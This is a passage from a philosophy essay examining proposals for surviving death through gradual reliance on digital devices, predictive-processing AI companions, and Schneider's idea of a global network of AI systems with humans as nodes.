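In *Slow Continuous Mind Uploading*, Clowes and Gärtner (2021) reply that the argument about Fernando applies only to sudden transfers. Suppose Otto had kept his notes on a smartphone from the start. If the phone is part of his mind, part of his mind is already digital, and nobody had to scan anything. Over the following decades he might rely on such systems for more and more, without his mind ever being transferred all at once. Clowes and Gärtner call this slow continuous uploading.

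They suggest that devices can contribute to who someone is in three ways. Devices can hold the memories from which people build their life stories. Patrick Jones, a deacon who has severe amnesia from repeated concussions, uses software to keep track of his memories. Devices can also help people plan and control themselves, as activity trackers do. Finally, they can become part of a skill, so an architect without her usual design program may be less able to be herself.

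Schneider and Corabi, who had heard an earlier version of this argument at the Lisbon conference, accept that devices spread thinking out in some sense, but deny that this makes losing the brain any less drastic. A heart-rate app takes one measurement and returns one number, while the parts of a brain exchange information through an enormous number of connections. They compare such apps to the glucose detectors in the pancreas, which send information to the brain but do not produce experience. Even if a person's mind did extend into a phone, it would not follow that the person could survive as the phone's contents.

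Clowes and Gärtner respond by questioning whether a mind has a conscious core with less important parts around it. Daniel Dennett argued that consciousness does not come together in any single place in the brain, and that the self is largely a product of the stories people tell about themselves. Thomas Metzinger regards the self as an illusion that the brain generates. If either is right, a computer might take over telling the stories or generating the illusion. Frankish's virtual mind might be even easier to transfer, because people acquire it from their culture and already use tools to run it.

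This weakens the idea of a core, but the brain could still be necessary. Consciousness could arise from many brain processes together, with none at the centre, and still end when they all stopped. Clowes and Gärtner admit that if the digital remainder of a person were not conscious, this "would seem to be the end of continuation". They also accept that their proposal fails if people are essentially animals, as some philosophers hold.

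They then ask whether a large discontinuity must be fatal. A caterpillar's body breaks down into a chemical soup inside the chrysalis, yet we regard the butterfly as the same individual. They imagine Theseia, who has relied on digital systems all her life. In old age, her software reminds her to send Christmas messages and keeps many of her commitments, and it carries on after her death. Perhaps she has survived in a different form, as a caterpillar does when it becomes a butterfly.

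The comparison with metamorphosis supports less than they need. Some of the caterpillar's tissues survive, including parts of its nervous system, and the rest supplies material for the new body. The same living insect exists in one place throughout, and it cannot become two butterflies. Metamorphosis therefore satisfies both Piccinini's principle and Schneider and Corabi's demand for continuity. Theseia's body, however, dies, and the remaining software could run in many copies. To match her case, the caterpillar would have to die while something it had used all its life continued without it.

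Clowes and Gärtner also say that Theseia's body replaces all its cells over ten years. But most neurons in the human cerebral cortex last a lifetime, so the brain is a poor example of this kind of renewal.

The story also skips the hardest step, which is replacing Theseia's brain. Her digital parts worked with her living brain until she died. Afterwards they run on the "latest AI-based personal instantiation technology", and something new has to do what her brain did. That replacement is sudden, however gradually she came to depend on her software.

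### Smart's lifelong companion

Clowes and Gärtner refer readers to *Predicting Me* for an explanation of how a machine might take over. In it, Smart (2021) starts from a theory of the brain called predictive processing. On the traditional account of perception, signals from the senses pass up through a series of brain regions, which detect increasingly abstract features. According to predictive processing, the higher regions constantly predict the activity of the lower ones, and only the errors travel upwards. The brain adjusts its connections to reduce these errors, and in doing so builds a model of whatever causes its sensory input.

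The model is generative, meaning it can produce the patterns of activity it predicts. A brain that has learned to recognise cats can therefore produce much of the same activity when no cat is there, which might explain imagination and dreams. Some philosophers, including Metzinger, describe even ordinary waking experience as a kind of hallucination that the senses keep under control.

Some machine-learning systems work in a similar way. Geoffrey Hinton trained a network on handwritten digits until it could produce new ones, and other researchers trained networks on photographs of galaxies to generate pictures of nonexistent galaxies. Smart imagines a more advanced system that accompanies someone throughout life. Cameras, sensitive artificial skin and smart fabrics would give it much the same input as the person's brain. Since it would have to make the same predictions, it might learn a similar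 model. After the person died, it could control a hologram or live in a virtual world, with a simulated body to supply the signals that emotions seem to depend on.

Smart calls this the first-person proposal. In his third-person proposal, the system would learn to predict the person's outward behavior, such as what they would buy or how they would reply in a conversation. That could produce a good imitation, but the first-person version is supposed to do more, because it would recreate the structure from which the person's perceptions, memories and dreams arose. If such a structure is enough to produce experiences, the system might have them too.

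The same input probably would not produce the same model, because the system would not start out organised like a baby's brain or decide where to look. To predict what a camera on someone's glasses will record next, it mostly has to learn about the streets, rooms and people around the wearer. It learns about the wearer only as far as their movements affect the picture, so it could end up modelling the person's world in detail but the person only sketchily. Smart concedes that reproducing the brain's abilities is a more daunting problem than collecting the data, and suggests storing the data until the technology is ready.

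### One life on four accounts

Suppose Ana starts recording what she sees and hears, her movements and her heartbeat when she is thirty. A system trained on the records reminds her of names, plans her days and drafts her letters, and by eighty she does little without it. After she dies, the system keeps writing to her daughter.

Piccinini leaves proposals of this kind to future work, but his principles imply that Ana is dead. Her records contain almost nothing about the activity of her neurons. The company that runs the system could also start a second copy that evening, and neither copy would have a better claim to be her. Schneider and Corabi would agree that she is dead because her consciousness was not on the company's computers, even though her records were there all along and nothing had to move from one city to another.

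Clowes and Gärtner could regard the system as Ana's successor. They distinguish survival from continuation, a weaker relation that Schneider and Corabi had illustrated with an embryo that splits into twins. Neither twin is the original embryo, but most people would not say that the embryo has died. Both twins continue it, so copying is less of a threat to continuation than to survival. For Smart, what the system learned to predict matters more. A system that learned to predict Ana's letters models her from the outside, but one that learned to predict what she saw, heard and felt might have acquired something like her own model of the world, even if she had never relied on the system.

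Ana's daughter might value the letters on any of these accounts. Ana would probably most want to know whether she will experience anything after her death. That depends on whether the system is conscious and whether its experiences would be hers. Her decades of reliance on the system might help to settle whose experiences they were, but they are no reason to think that the system has experiences at all.

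### Schneider's global brain

In her 2024 lectures in Lisbon, Schneider asks whether people are becoming parts of something larger. She argues that some AI systems, such as language models, are already "hyperintelligent", meaning that they far exceed people at some tasks and do badly at others. She also argues that one or more of these systems will link apps, search engines and sensors around the world into a network that adapts and may form goals of its own. People who both supply the network with information and respond to what it sends back become "d-nodes", or dynamical nodes, in a global brain. Schneider thinks that social media users already play this role, and that the network either exists or will probably exist within five to ten years.

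"Brain" may be too strong a word for this network. Shoppers and prices influence each other, but that does not make an economy a brain. Schneider does require the network to have abilities such as memory, attention and prediction, but she does not claim it would be conscious. Joining it would not let anyone survive death, and she still doubts that copying a brain's connections would transfer a person's consciousness or identity.

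The argument also does not depend on the extended mind thesis. Critics of that thesis object that information from a laptop reaches the brain only through the senses, without the close integration found among the brain's own parts. Schneider leaves the matter open, but she suspects that using a laptop does not extend a person's cognition, whereas a well-integrated implant would. If she is right, slow continuous uploading does not begin when people start to rely on their phones, and Ana's system was never part of her mind.

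Schneider adds that users cannot easily tell where such a network begins and ends, because one app can serve several networks with different owners. This would be a problem for Ana even if her system had been part of her mind. The software that wrote to her daughter might also serve millions of other people, and it would be hard to say which part of it was Ana.
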